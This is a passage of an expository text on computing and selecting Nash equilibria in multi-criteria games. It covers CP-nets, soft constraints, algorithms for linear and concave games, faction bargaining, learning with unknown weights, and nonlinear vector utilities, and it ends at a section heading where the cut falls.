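Researchers had already described equilibria by comparing strategy profiles. *Analysis of Cognitive Radio Scenes Based on Non-cooperative Game Theoretical Modelling* (2012), which models radio devices as players, calls a comparison generative for a type of equilibrium if its undominated profiles are exactly the equilibria of that type. To compare profiles x and y in this way for Nash equilibria, we count for each profile the players who would gain by switching alone to their strategy in the other. The profile with the lower count is better.

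At a Nash equilibrium the count is always zero, so no profile is better. If x is not an equilibrium, some player gains by changing strategy alone, which gives another profile y. The count is then 1 from x to y and 0 from y to x, so y is better. Unlike the cone C, this comparison can rank two profiles in which several players' strategies differ. But it does not come from a cone, so the methods of vector optimisation do not apply to it directly. *Computing Strong Nash Equilibria for Multiplayer Games* (2014) defines a comparison of this kind for strong equilibria.

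A closer parallel to the cone C comes from research on recording one person's preferences. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, lists preferences one feature at a time with all else equal, such as red wine over white if the meal includes meat. An outcome is optimal if no change to a single feature improves it. Apt, Rossi and Venable (2007), in *Comparing the notions of optimality in CP-nets, strategic games and soft constraints*, treat each feature as a player who chooses its value. They prove that the optimal outcomes of the CP-net are exactly the Nash equilibria of the resulting game. The translation also works in reverse if players are never indifferent between two of their strategies.

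Their example of a CP-net without an optimal outcome has two features, and its improvements cycle through the same four outcomes as odds and evens without randomising. But they treat chains of improvements differently from Feinstein and Rudloff. In a CP-net, one outcome is better than another if a series of single improvements leads to it. A CP-net of the prisoner's dilemma would therefore rank mutual N above mutual C. This makes sense if the preferences belong to one person, who gains at each step, but not if they belong to two players, who each lose when the other moves.

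The translation lets us apply results from one field to the other. If the features can be ordered so that each depends only on earlier ones, we can quickly find the single optimal outcome by choosing the best value of each feature in turn. Apt and colleagues extend this result to games whose players can be ordered like this. These games have a single Nash equilibrium, which we can find in the same way.

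### Soft constraints

Apt and colleagues also compare games with soft constraint problems, in which each constraint scores every combination of values of a few variables. In a weighted problem, the scores are costs, and the best solution has the lowest total cost. In a fuzzy problem, the scores lie between 0 and 1, and a solution is rated by its lowest score.

#### From soft constraints to games

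To turn such a problem into a game, Apt and colleagues treat each variable as a player whose payoff combines the scores of the constraints that involve that variable. In a weighted problem, every optimal solution is then a Nash equilibrium, because a player who changes his value affects only the constraints that involve him, and so changes the total cost by exactly as much as his own. In the terms of the previous section, the negative of the total cost is a potential for the game.

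As with other potentials, some equilibria may not be optimal.

In a fuzzy problem, an optimal solution need not be an equilibrium. Suppose one constraint scores 0.9 if variables x and y match and 0.6 if they differ, while another, on y and z, scores 0.2 if z = b and 0.1 if z = a. A solution's overall score is its lowest constraint score, so all four solutions with z = b are optimal, with a score of 0.2. In two of them x differs from y, and the player who controls x would gain by matching y, although the overall score would stay at 0.2.

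Apt and colleagues also state that every optimal solution of a weighted problem is a joint Pareto optimum of the game. This holds if every constraint involves the same number of variables, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose two neighbours each decide whether to pay 3 for a flood barrier, and a flood costs 4 unless both pay. Each neighbour has one private constraint, and they share another. The total cost is 4 if neither pays, 7 if one pays and 6 if both do, so the optimal solution is for neither to pay.

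In the game, however, each neighbour's payoff includes the full cost of the flood. Each loses 4 if neither pays and only 3 if both do, so both are better off if both pay. The proof combines the gains of several players without allowing for the constraints they share. The cooperation gap between the farms on the lake has the same cause.

#### From games to soft constraints

In *Comparing the Notions of Optimality in Strategic Games and Soft Constraints*, Apt and colleagues also translate in the other direction. Each player's payoff becomes a separate entry in a list of scores, and lists are compared by dominance. The optimal solutions are then the joint Pareto optima of the game. This is the joint problem from the start of this section, so the translation does not find the equilibria.

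Apt and colleagues use an earlier translation by Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello, which turns a game into hard constraints that only its pure Nash equilibria satisfy. If we add these to the soft constraints, the optimal solutions are the equilibria that no other equilibrium dominates, provided the game has a pure equilibrium. The equilibrium condition limits which profiles are feasible, and we then compare those profiles by ordinary Pareto dominance. Feinstein and Rudloff instead build the equilibrium condition into the comparison itself, so it can't be used to choose between equilibria.

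In the prisoner's dilemma, only the outcome where both players choose N satisfies the hard constraints, so it is the optimal solution of the combined problem. Apt and colleagues find equilibria that are also joint Pareto optima by solving the soft and hard problems separately and keeping the solutions common to both. The prisoner's dilemma has no such solutions.

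## Computing all equilibria of a game

Feinstein and Rudloff's theorem gives a procedure for finding every equilibrium of a game. We find all Pareto optima of each player's problem in the plain form and keep the profiles that are optimal for every player.

Finding the Pareto optima is the hard part, because we need all of them. Methods for problems with several objectives usually return a finite sample, and the samples for two players may have no profile in common even when the full sets do. Whether we can compute the full sets depends on the form of the payoffs.

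### Linear games

The procedure is exact if all payoffs and constraints are linear. The feasible profiles then form a polytope, whose faces are its corners, edges, sides and so on, including the polytope itself. If one point inside a face is Pareto optimal, so is the whole face, because some positive weights give that point the highest score, and a linear score that is highest inside a face is constant on it. Each player's Pareto optima therefore form a finite union of faces.

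Feinstein and Rudloff give an example with two players who each choose two numbers. Player 1 chooses a between 0 and 5 and b between 0 and 2.5, and maximises 2a + b. Player 2 chooses c between 0 and 1.5 and d between 0 and 6, and maximises 2c + 3d. Each has two further limits:

- Player 1 needs 4a + b ≤ K, where K = (16c + d)/3, and a + 2b ≤ 5.
- Player 2 needs c + 2d ≤ M, where M = 10b − 15a, and 4c + d ≤ 6.

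The players affect each other only through K and M, so we can solve this game by hand. Player 1's best response has two cases:

- If K is at most 2.5, he chooses a = 0 and b = K.
- If K is larger, he chooses a = (2K − 5)/7 and b = (5 − a)/2.

Player 2's best response has three:

- If M is at most 1.5, he chooses c = M and d = 0.
- If M is between 1.5 and 12, he chooses c = (12 − M)/7 and d = 6 − 4c.
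- If M is 12 or more, he chooses c = 0 and d = 6.

Each case is one face of that player's Pareto optima, so there are six pairs of faces to intersect. Four pairs meet in one point each and the other two do not meet, so the game has exactly four equilibria, E1 to E4 in this table.

| Point | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| E3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| E4 | 1.188 | 1.906 | 1.248 | 0 |
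| E5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.125 | 5.5 |
| E6 | 1.175 | 1.9125 | 1.5 | 0 |
| E7 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| E8 | 0.145 | 1.418 | 0 | 6 |

Larger games require software, and standard solvers may not accept the unusual cones in the original form of the theorem. In our example, that form has an objective with six entries. The plain form gives each player an ordinary linear problem with five criteria, or four after the reduction described earlier. For player 1, the five criteria are (c, d, −c, −d, 2a + b).

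The solver must return whole Pareto optimal faces, but many algorithms return only the corners. In the example of the two farms with different water licences, farm 1's Pareto optima form the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and farm 2's form the segment from (0, 0.75) to (1, 0.25). The segments cross at the equilibrium (0.5, 0.5) but share no corner, so comparing only corners would suggest that the game has no equilibrium.

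Equilibria can also fill whole segments. In a second example by Feinstein and Rudloff, player 2 may no longer choose a strategy that violates player 1's constraint 4a + b ≤ K. The equilibria are now E1, E4 and every point on the segments from E2 to E5 and from E5 to E3. At E5, player 2 could raise his payoff from 16.75 to 18 by switching to c = 0 and d = 6. But the switch is not allowed, because it would lower K from 2.5 to 2 while 4a + b is 2.5.

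Feinstein and Rudloff knew of no earlier method that finds all the equilibria in these two examples. *A branch-and-bound algorithm for non-convex Nash equilibrium problems* (Kirst, Schwarze and Stein, 2022) lists a few methods that compute all equilibria for special classes of games, including one for games with polyhedral structure, so the linear case may not have been entirely new.

### Linear games with payoff lists

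In a third example, player 1's payoff is the list (2a, b) and player 2's is (2c, 3d), and both players must respect all the limits. Each player's problem now has six criteria, or five after the same reduction. The Pareto equilibria are the union of four polytopes, with these corners:

- E1, E3, E4 and E8
- E2, E3, E5 and E8
- E3, E5, E6 and E7
- E3, E4 and E6

With equal weights on the criteria, the payoffs are again 2a + b and 2c + 3d. The equilibria of that weighted game are E1 and the points on a bent line from E2 through E5, E3 and E6 to E4. They therefore don't include two corners, E7 and E8, or most of the points in the four polytopes.

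The missing corners are equilibria only under unequal weights. At E7, player 1 produces no a, which is optimal for him only if he puts at most 1/5 of the weight on his first criterion. Player 2 must put at least 6/7 of the weight on his first criterion. At E8, player 1 must weigh his first criterion at least twice as heavily as his second.

Averaging the equilibria that a given pair of weights produces does not fill in the gaps, as the triangle with corners E3, E4 and E6 shows. All three corners are equilibria under equal weights, and every point of the triangle is a Pareto equilibrium. But halfway between E3 and E4, where c is about 1.124 and d is 1, player 2 can raise 2c + 3d from 5.25 to 5.32 by switching to c = 1.268 and d = 0.928.

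This is because player 2's best response bends. As M rises from 1.25 at E4 to 5 at E3, his best c rises to 1.5 at E6 and then falls to 1. The straight line from E4 to E3 cuts off this bend. If player 2's weights are instead in the ratio 3 to 4, his score is proportional to c + 2d, the quantity that M limits. All points on the limit are then equally good for him, and every point in the triangle is an equilibrium of that one weighted game.

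Averaging two Pareto equilibria can also give a point that is not a Pareto equilibrium. Halfway between E1 and E2, player 2 has c = 0 and d = 3, and he could raise both. We therefore need to know which corners belong to the same polytope, and we can determine this from the faces.

### Concave games

If the payoffs are not linear, a player's Pareto optima can have curved boundaries, which no finite list of corners describes exactly. Feinstein and colleagues therefore aim for a set that contains all the equilibria and whose points are all at least approximate equilibria. This works because the plain form, as noted earlier, also identifies the approximate equilibria.

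Their algorithm requires a convex, closed and bounded set of feasible profiles. Each payoff must be concave in the whole profile, not just in the player's own strategy. Either the shared constraint set must be a polytope or each player must have a separate convex constraint.

To see how the algorithm works, let vᵢ(x₋ᵢ) be the highest payoff that player i can reach against x₋ᵢ. Under these assumptions vᵢ is a concave function, so its graph is a curved roof over the space of the other players' strategies. A profile is a best response for player i when his payoff touches the roof. The algorithm takes three steps for each player:

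1. It approximates the roof from below with flat pieces. It finds a finite set of profiles whose payoff lists, when averaged, come within ε₁ of the roof everywhere. The result is an approximation of what vector optimisation calls the upper image, the set of all lists that some feasible profile matches or beats.
2. It discards the faces that are only weakly efficient. The boundary of the upper image contains many lists that others dominate, such as those with the same x₋ᵢ but a lower payoff. Only the flat pieces of the roof remain.
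3. It projects back to profiles. For each flat piece, it looks for the profiles whose payoff reaches that piece or rises above it. These form a convex set, which the algorithm approximates by a polytope to within ε₂ and then enlarges by ε₂ so that nothing is lost.

The union of the enlarged sets is player i's candidate set, and the output is the intersection of all the players' candidate sets.

The output contains every equilibrium because each player's equilibrium payoff is his best payoff against the others' strategies, and the approximate best payoff is never higher than the true one. Any profile that reaches the approximate best payoff gives the player at most ε₁ less than the true one. Enlarging the set by ε₂ adds nearby profiles, for which the player's payoff and his best payoff can each differ by up to Lε₂, where L is the most that any payoff can change per unit of change in the strategies.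 Feinstein and colleagues conclude that every profile in the output is an ε-approximate equilibrium for ε = ε₁ + 2Lε₂.

The last step of this argument needs care when players share a constraint, because a small change in the others' strategies can make new strategies feasible for a player. Suppose player 1 chooses x₁ between 0 and 10 and wants it large, player 2 chooses x₂ between 0 and 1 and wants it small, and both must respect x₁ ≤ 10x₂. The equilibria are the profiles with x₁ = 10x₂. If both error levels are 0.01, the formula gives ε = 0.03, but the output can contain (5, 0.51), where player 1 could gain 0.1. No equilibrium is lost, and the error still shrinks to zero with ε₁ and ε₂, but its size also depends on how steep the constraint is.

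#### Two countries that pollute

One of the paper's examples is a pollution game in which two countries choose emissions x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1. Country 1 earns 1.1 per unit of emissions, country 2 earns 2, and each suffers damage of (x₁ + x₂)²/2. A treaty requires x₁ + 0.4x₂ ≤ 1.

With ε₁ = ε₂ = 0.01 and L = 2.1, the total error is 0.052. The treaty's limit is not steep enough to invalidate the bound here. The algorithm returns a small area around an isolated point and a thin strip around a line segment. We can check this by hand against the exact equilibria, which are the point (0.1, 1) and the segment from (14/15, 1/6) to (1, 0).

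At the isolated equilibrium (0.1, 1), country 2 emits as much as it can and country 1 does not want to emit more. On the segment, both countries would like to emit more but the treaty stops them. The payoffs to countries 1 and 2 are −0.495 and 1.395 at the isolated equilibrium, and 0.6 and −0.5 at (1, 0). A method that returned only one equilibrium would give a misleading picture of this game.

A small error in payoffs can correspond to a much larger error in strategies. In another of the paper's examples, the only equilibrium is (1/4, −1/4) and the total error is 0.016. Some profiles in which a player's strategy is about 0.18 from its equilibrium value are still 0.016-approximate equilibria, because a payoff changes very little near its maximum. The algorithm's output is smaller than the set of all 0.016-approximate equilibria, so it locates the equilibrium better than one would expect from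 the error bound alone.

#### Where the method fails

Joint concavity is a strong requirement. Even the duopoly with costless production violates it, because firm 1's profit x₁(12 − x₁ − x₂) is concave in x₁ but not in both outputs together. In this case we can repair the problem by subtracting x₂²/4 from firm 1's payoff, which gives

12x₁ − (x₁ + x₂/2)².

The resulting function is jointly concave, and the equilibria are unchanged because firm 1 cannot influence the term we subtracted. Feinstein and colleagues use the same method in a model of people who search for trading partners.

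The device doesn't help with mixed strategies, because a player's expected payoff is linear in his own probabilities and lacks the curvature the device relies on. In odds and evens, player 1's payoff is (1 − 2x₁)(1 − 2x₂). His best payoff is 1 if player 2 is certain to say one or certain to say zero, but it falls to 0 at x₂ = 1/2. Averaging the values at the two ends would put his best payoff at 1 for every x₂. No profile with x₂ = 1/2 reaches that payoff, so the algorithm would discard the only equilibrium.

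The number of criteria also grows with the number of players. If the other players choose m numbers in total, player i's problem has m + 2 criteria. With five players who choose three numbers each, every player's problem has 14 criteria. The largest example that Feinstein and colleagues compute has three players who choose one number each.

### Two-player games with mixed strategies

When two players mix over finitely many pure strategies, each player's best payoff is a convex function of the opponent's probabilities. Its graph consists of finitely many flat pieces, so it has finitely many corners. Feinstein, Löhne and Rudloff (2025), in *Computing all Nash equilibria of low-rank bi-matrix games*, find all these corners for both players. They then check, for every pair of corners with one from each graph, whether both players get their best payoff.

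In odds and evens, player 1's best payoff is |1 − 2x₂| and player 2's is |1 − 2x₁|. Each has corners at 0, 1/2 and 1, which gives nine pairs (x₁, x₂). Of these, only (1/2, 1/2) gives both players their best payoffs. At (0, 0), for example, player 1 gets his best payoff of 1, but player 2 gets −1 when he could get 1.

The pairs that pass are the corners of the equilibrium set. Every equilibrium is an average of them, but as in the linear games, only some averages are equilibria. The full set is a finite union of products. In each product, player 1 may use any strategy from one polytope and player 2 any strategy from another.

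To find the corners, we can treat player 1's payoff against each of player 2's pure strategies as a separate criterion. Player 2's mixed strategy then gives the weights on these criteria, and player 1's weakly Pareto optimal strategies are exactly those that are best responses to some mixed strategy of player 2. A solver for linear vector optimisation problems can therefore find the corners directly.

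The same paper shows how to shrink some very large games. If a payoff table has rank 2, a player's payoff depends on the opponent's probabilities only through two numbers. With two such 100-by-100 tables, we can usually replace each player's 100 probabilities with four numbers and solve a 4-by-4 game instead. For ten random games with 500 strategies per player and tables of rank at most 2, the reduced games took about 10 seconds each on a desktop computer.

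The reduced game has constraints, because the four numbers must lie in a polytope. We could remove these constraints by treating each corner of the polytope as a pure strategy, but this can make the computation slower. In a 2-by-2 game whose strategy sets have eight corners each, the direct method found 5 corner equilibria in about 0.1 seconds. After conversion to an 8-by-8 game without constraints, the same software found 148 in about 20 seconds.

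### The shape of the equilibrium set with several criteria

These methods for mixed strategies assume that each player has a single payoff number. When each player has a list of payoffs, the set of equilibria may not be a finite union of polytopes, as the curve in Borm and colleagues' three-by-three example shows. An algorithm that returns a finite list of corners cannot describe such a set exactly.

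For any set I of player 1's pure strategies, Borm and colleagues define the stability region U(I) as the set of player 2's mixed strategies against which every mixture of the strategies in I is an undominated reply. They define U(J) in the same way for any set J of player 2's pure strategies. A profile is an equilibrium exactly when, for some I and J, player 1's strategy mixes only strategies in I and lies in U(J), and player 2's strategy mixes only strategies in J and lies in U(I).

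There are finitely many choices of I and J, so the equilibria form a finite union of polytopes if each stability region does. With one criterion per player, each region is a polytope because every mixture of two pure best responses is also a best response, and we can describe the region by linear inequalities.

When payoffs are vectors, two strategies can both be undominated while a mixture of them is dominated. In the example, suppose player 2 plays L, C and R with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Player 1's rows T, M and B then give (0.6, 0.6), (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8). No row dominates another, but mixing M and B equally gives (0.4, 0.4), which is worse than T in both criteria. The curve separates the strategies of player 2 against which such mixtures are undominated from those against which they are dominated.

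This cannot happen if one player has only two pure strategies. Suppose player 1 has only T and B. Against any strategy of player 2, his possible payoff lists form a segment, so a mixture can beat T in every criterion only if B does. T is therefore a weakly undominated reply wherever it is at least as good as B in some criterion. This condition is linear for each criterion, so the set of player 2's strategies against which T is weakly undominated is a union of polytopes, one for each criterion.

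Player 2's conditions are harder to handle if he has several criteria, because his weights multiply player 1's probabilities, which makes the conditions polynomial instead of linear. But player 1's strategy is a single number p, so the values of p that satisfy finitely many polynomial conditions form finitely many intervals. The equilibrium set is therefore still a finite union of polytopes, although Borm and colleagues can write down the inequalities for these polytopes only if player 2 has a single criterion.

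They work with weak Pareto equilibria because the set of these always includes its boundary, while the set of Pareto equilibria may not. Suppose row T always gives player 1 the payoffs (1, 0), row B gives him (0, q), where q is the probability that player 2 plays R, and player 2 is indifferent. For any positive q, every strategy of player 1 is undominated. At q = 0, T dominates B, so only T is undominated. The Pareto equilibria therefore form a square with most of one side missing, and a program that stores polytopes by their corners would wrongly include that side.

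### Searching without concavity

Some algorithms avoid these restrictions on payoffs by ruling out regions that contain no equilibrium. Kirst and colleagues assume that payoffs are continuous and that each strategy variable lies in a fixed interval, so the strategy profiles form a box. Their algorithm splits this box into smaller ones and discards any in which some player would do better at every profile by switching to the same fixed strategy.

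In odds and evens, for example, the box in which x₁ is at most 1/4 and x₂ is at least 3/4 contains no equilibrium, because player 1's payoff there is at most −0.25 and he would get at least 0.5 by choosing x₁ = 1. The algorithm can compute such bounds for a whole box without checking each point. The boxes it does not discard cover all the equilibria and converge to the equilibrium set as the algorithm continues.

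The same test would work for payoff lists if it required the fixed strategy to be better in every criterion throughout the box. The surviving boxes would then cover all the weak Pareto equilibria. The algorithm also applies to players who mix two pure strategies, since a probability lies between 0 and 1. With three or more pure strategies, the probabilities must add up to 1, so they no longer fill a box. The number of boxes can also grow quickly. For example, six strategy numbers give a million boxes if we divide each number's interval into ten parts.

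Other recent algorithms search in a similar way but stop at one equilibrium. *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* (2025) handles finite games with several players by minimising a penalty that is zero exactly at the equilibria. Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, so the search can stop when the penalty reaches zero. *Branch-and-Cut for Computing Approximate Equilibria of Mixed-Integer Generalized Nash Games* (2025) covers games in which some strategies must be whole numbers and each player has their own constraints. Such a game may have no equilibrium, and the algorithm either finds an approximate one or proves that none exists.

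## Choosing a strategy or an outcome in practice

Even after a program has found every equilibrium of a game, someone still has to choose a strategy or an outcome. How to choose depends on what that person controls, what they know about the players' preferences, and whether they can change the rules.

### Players and planners

Suppose the harm to the neighbour is s = 2 and both factories put weight 0.7 on profit and 0.3 on air. Their weighted payoffs, with A's first, are:

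| | B clean | B dirty |
|---|---|---|
| **A clean** | 3.3, 3.3 | 1.3, 3.7 |
| **A dirty** | 3.7, 1.3 | 1.7, 1.7 |

A factory gains 0.4 by running dirty, whatever its neighbour does. The manager of a single factory should therefore run dirty and expect 1.7. Each factory would get 3.3 if both ran clean, but he can't bring this about, because he controls only his own factory and knows that the other manager will run dirty too.

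A common owner of the two factories should choose a joint optimum and has no reason to look for equilibria. At s = 2, a joint optimum is a profile in which at least one factory runs clean for certain. To pick one, he has to decide what share μ to give A's weighted payoff, leaving 1 − μ for B's. Raising p changes his total at the rate 0.4μ − 2(1 − μ), which is positive only if μ is above 5/6. He therefore wants both factories clean unless one of them counts more than five times as much as the other.

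Two separate firms that can sign a binding contract are in the owner's position, except that both must agree. Neither will sign for less than the 1.7 it gets without a contract. For example, it is a joint optimum for A to run clean and B to run dirty, but A would refuse because it would get only 1.3.

Felten, Ucak and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *MOMAland*, a collection of test environments for programs that learn to act in multi-criteria games. When all agents share one list of rewards, the program computes the joint optima and a person picks one. For example, when agents form up around a target, the person chooses between a tighter formation and a lower risk of collisions. When each agent has its own known utility, the program looks for a Nash equilibrium instead.

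Their definitions also show how easily Pareto equilibria and joint optima can be confused. They describe a Pareto equilibrium correctly, calling it a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, but define the set of these equilibria as the profiles that no other profile dominates for all players together, which is the set of joint optima. For the factories whose smoke blows away, this set excludes "both dirty", the only Pareto equilibrium, and includes "both clean", which is not an equilibrium because each factory would deviate from it.

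### Where the weights come from

A player who knows his own weights may still have to guess the other players' weights, because his best response usually depends on what they do. Their past choices provide some evidence. A factory that ran dirty at s = 2 must put at least half the weight on profit, and a choice among more options can bound the weight from above and below.

A player is sometimes an organisation whose members want different things. Roemer (2005), in *Games with vector-valued payoffs and their application to competition between organizations*, treats each criterion as the aim of a faction within the player, and models the factions as bargaining with each other. He relates this to party unanimity Nash equilibrium, a concept from the study of elections. Under this concept, a party changes its platform only if all its factions agree.

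*Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solution Equilibria* (De Marco and Morgan, 2009) describes Roemer's model of bargaining between factions in an organisation. If the factions fail to agree, the organisation uses a fixed status quo strategy. If they agree, they choose the strategy that maximises the product of their gains over the status quo, with each gain raised to a power that measures that faction's bargaining strength. Roemer shows that every Pareto equilibrium results from such bargaining for suitable strengths.

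A faction's bargaining strength is different from the weight on its criterion. Suppose that factory A's profit faction has strength β and its air faction has strength 1 − β. If the status quo is one of A's strategies, the factions have nothing to bargain over, because any change in p helps one and hurts the other. Suppose instead that, if talks fail, each faction expects the worst result that A could choose for it, given q. This is p = 0 for the profit faction and p = 1 for the air faction. Their gains from an agreement on p are then p and 1 − p, and the product p^β(1 − p)^(1−β) is largest at p = β.

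A factory that puts weight 0.7 on profit always runs dirty, while one whose profit faction has strength 0.7 runs dirty 70% of the time. The factions' strengths determine which mixture the factory chooses, although any mixture is optimal only when the weights are 1/2 each.

De Marco and Morgan replace Roemer's solution with one that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, which does not depend on the factions' strengths. For each faction, we compute the most that it could gain over the disagreement point. The factions then choose the undominated result at which each gets the same fraction of its maximum gain. In the factory, each could gain at most 1, so they settle on p = 1/2. De Marco and Morgan prove that, with two criteria, an equilibrium exists if each payoff is continuous and is concave in the player's own strategy, and if the disagreement points vary continuously with the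 other players' strategies and always leave room for both factions to gain.

This selects a single equilibrium of the factory game, p = q = 1/2, in which each factory gets (2.5, 2.5) at s = 2. Each would get (3, 4) if both ran clean. Bargaining inside each factory settles the conflict between its own criteria, but the factories do not bargain with each other.

### Preparing for unknown weights

If we know nothing about the weights, we can report the whole set of Pareto equilibria, since by the weighting theorem these are exactly the equilibria that arise from some choice of positive weights. If there is an ideal equilibrium, it remains an equilibrium whatever the weights are. Otherwise we can first do the work that does not depend on the weights, then solve the game once we have them.

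Lin and colleagues develop this approach for Markov games in which the players must learn the rewards and the transition probabilities by playing. Their method has two phases:

- In the first phase, the players explore together. They all receive the same artificial reward, which is large wherever the estimates of the game are still uncertain, and they choose the joint action that promises the most of it. An equilibrium of this common exploration game would not be good enough, because players who share a payoff can get stuck at a poor equilibrium.
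- In the second phase, somebody supplies weights for every player, and a solver finds a Nash equilibrium of the estimated game with those weights. New weights require another run of the solver but no new data.

The first phase needs a number of episodes, or complete plays of the game, of the order of

H⁴S²A/ε²,

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of joint actions and ε the error we accept. With high probability, every equilibrium that the second phase returns is then an ε-approximate equilibrium of the true game, for all weights at once, even if somebody chose them after seeing the data.

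The error of a weighted average of estimates is at most the largest error among them. So if every criterion's reward estimate is accurate, the weighted reward is equally accurate for any weights. The transition probabilities do not depend on the weights. If the estimated value of every combination of strategies is within η of the true value, a player who cannot gain by changing strategy in the estimated game can gain at most 2η by doing so in the true one.

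Lin and colleagues get a bound of the same order for a method that is given the weights from the start, so not having them in advance does not change the order of the bound. The number of criteria affects the bound only through logarithms. The number of joint actions is a more serious problem, since it doubles with every additional player who has two actions. The method also assumes that one central learner collects the data and that the solver finds exact equilibria. It returns one equilibrium for each choice of weights and can miss others.

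#### Measuring the error

When the weights are known, the natural measure of error is the Nash gap, the most that any player could add to his weighted payoff by changing his strategy alone. When the weights are unknown, Lin and colleagues use what they call the weak Pareto-Nash gap. For each change of strategy that a player could make alone, we take his smallest gain across his criteria. The gap is the largest of these gains over all players and changes. If it is 0.1, no player can improve all his criteria by more than 0.1 at once by changing strategy alone.

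The smallest of several gains is never more than their weighted average, so the weak gap is at most the Nash gap under any weights. When we know the game, we can compute the weak gap with one linear programme per player. It is zero exactly at the weak Pareto equilibria, so it is of little use to a player who knows his weights. At s = 2, "both clean" has a weak gap of zero, but a factory with weight 0.7 on profit would gain 0.4 by deviating.

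A choice can have a zero gap even when it is dominated. In the earlier example with one player and two actions worth (0, 0) and (1, 0), choosing the first has a gap of 0, because switching improves only one criterion. Requiring positive weights doesn't help, because with weight λ on the first criterion the player gains λ by switching, which is positive but can be as close to zero as we like. The same happens when the smoke blows away and both factories run clean, because running dirty raises a factory's profit and leaves its own air unchanged.

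If we know the payoffs exactly, the linear programme that tests for Pareto equilibria will detect whether a player can gain in one criterion without losing in another. With estimated payoffs we can't be sure. Enough data will separate (1, 0), which dominates (0, 0), from (1, −0.001), which does not, but with any fixed amount of data some losses will be too small to detect. This is a good reason to use weak Pareto equilibria in learning, provided we remember that a player at one may still be able to make such a gain.

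#### Experiments

Lin and colleagues tested a version of their method in four simulated games with two agents and two criteria. In one, predators can catch small prey nearby or look for a distant stag worth ten times as much, and each is penalised for its own movement. In another, two agents control neighbouring traffic signals. After training, they drew 60 random sets of weights and searched for the change of strategy that would benefit each agent most.

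| Game | Average Nash gap, two-phase method | Average Nash gap, four alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | 10.5 | 25.5 to 26.3 |
| Traffic signals | 7.1 | 13.7 to 14.2 |
| Race for resources | 3.1 | 15.5 to 18.9 |
| Negotiation | 5.8 | 18.5 to 20.6 |

Lin and colleagues designed the games to contain valuable options that undirected exploration rarely finds. They compared their method with alternatives that included exploring at random, training with equal weights, and having each agent train separately with random weights. Their method reached the important states in 30 to 48% of training episodes, compared with less than 0.05% for the alternatives without the exploration reward. The advantage disappeared when they made these states easy to reach.

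In the predator game, the largest remaining gap over the test weights was 43.4, while the agents' average weighted payoff was 19.2. These strategies are therefore far from an equilibrium for some weights, as we might expect after limited training.

### Utilities that are not weighted sums

Some preferences cannot be represented by a weighted sum of the criteria. Röpke, Roijers and colleagues (2022), in *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games with Vectorial Payoffs*, consider a commuter who wants his journeys to be both fast and comfortable, and whose utility is the product of the two scores. If he gets (2, 0) on half the days and (0, 2) on the other half, his utility is 0 every day, so it averages 0. But his average scores are (1, 1), which give a utility of 1.

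With a weighted sum, applying the utility to each outcome and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first. With any other utility, we have to choose the order. Applying the utility to each outcome first is called "expected scalarised returns", and it suits a player who plays once or cares about every single result. Applying it to the average list of payoffs is called "scalarised expected returns", and it suits a player who plays many times and cares about the total.

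A player who cares about each outcome can face one who cares about the average over many rounds. In an example from Röpke and colleagues, two residents of an apartment building share a small gym. A casual visitor cares about each visit and always does best by running. An athlete wants a balanced training programme, and his utility is the product of his gains in fitness and strength. While the visitor runs, the athlete's gains in fitness and strength are (4, 1) from running and (1, 4) from lifting weights. If we applied his utility to each session, every plan would give him a utility of 4. Applied to the average, an even mixture gives (2.5, 2.5) and a utility of 6.25, so in equilibrium he alternates. *A Study of Nash Equilibria in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games* (Röpke, Roijers and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an employer who cares about the balance of the whole team, while each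 applicant has one interview.

#### When equilibria exist

If the utilities apply to each outcome, we can replace every list in the table with its utility. The result is an ordinary finite game, which always has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. If they apply to averages, there may be none. Röpke and colleagues give this game, in which each player's utility is the sum of the squares of his two entries:

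| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 gets (2, 0), 2 gets (1, 0) | 1 gets (1, 0), 2 gets (0, 2) |
| **B** | 1 gets (0, 1), 2 gets (2, 0) | 1 gets (0, 2), 2 gets (0, 1) |

Player 1 gets a utility of 4 if the actions match and 1 if they differ, and player 2 gets the reverse, so there is no pure equilibrium. There is no mixed equilibrium either if utilities are applied to expected payoffs, because a mixture of two different payoff lists always has a lower utility than the better of them. A player would mix only if both actions gave him the same expected list, but action A always gives player 1 something in the first criterion and nothing in the second, while B does the opposite. The same is true of player 2's two actions. If utilities are instead applied to each outcome, the game is matching pennies, and in equilibrium both players choose each action with probability 1/2.

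Röpke and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if every utility is continuous and quasiconcave. A player with a quasiconcave utility likes balance, in the sense that he never ranks an average of two lists below the worse of the two. The proof treats each mixed strategy as a single choice from a continuous range. A player's expected list is linear in his own probabilities, so his utility is quasiconcave in them, and a standard existence theorem for games with continuous strategies applies. The athlete's product utility is quasiconcave, but the sum of squares is not.

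#### When the two readings agree

Even if equilibria exist under both readings, the two readings may have no equilibrium in common. Suppose two players always receive the same payoff list, which is (1, 0) if both choose A, (0, 1) if they choose differently and (−10, 0) if both choose B. Each player's utility is 0.1p₁ + max(0, p₁)·max(0, p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the first and second entries.

If the utility function is applied to each outcome, the utilities are 0.1, 0 and −1. Choosing A is then better whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose A. If the function is applied to average payoffs instead, this is not an equilibrium. Against A, a player who chooses A with probability x gets average payoffs (x, 1 − x), which have utility 0.1x + x(1 − x). This is highest at x = 11/20, where it equals 0.3025, compared with 0.1 for choosing A for certain. One equilibrium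 is for one player to choose A for certain and the other to choose A with probability 11/20.

A pure equilibrium under the averages reading is always an equilibrium under the outcomes reading, because a player who can't gain by any mixture can't gain by any pure action either. The converse holds if the utilities are quasiconvex, meaning that an average of two lists of payoffs is never better than the better of the two, because then no player gains by mixing. In that case we can find all the pure equilibria by replacing each list with its utility and checking the cells one by one, without knowing which players care about outcomes and which about averages.

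#### Utilities and Pareto equilibria

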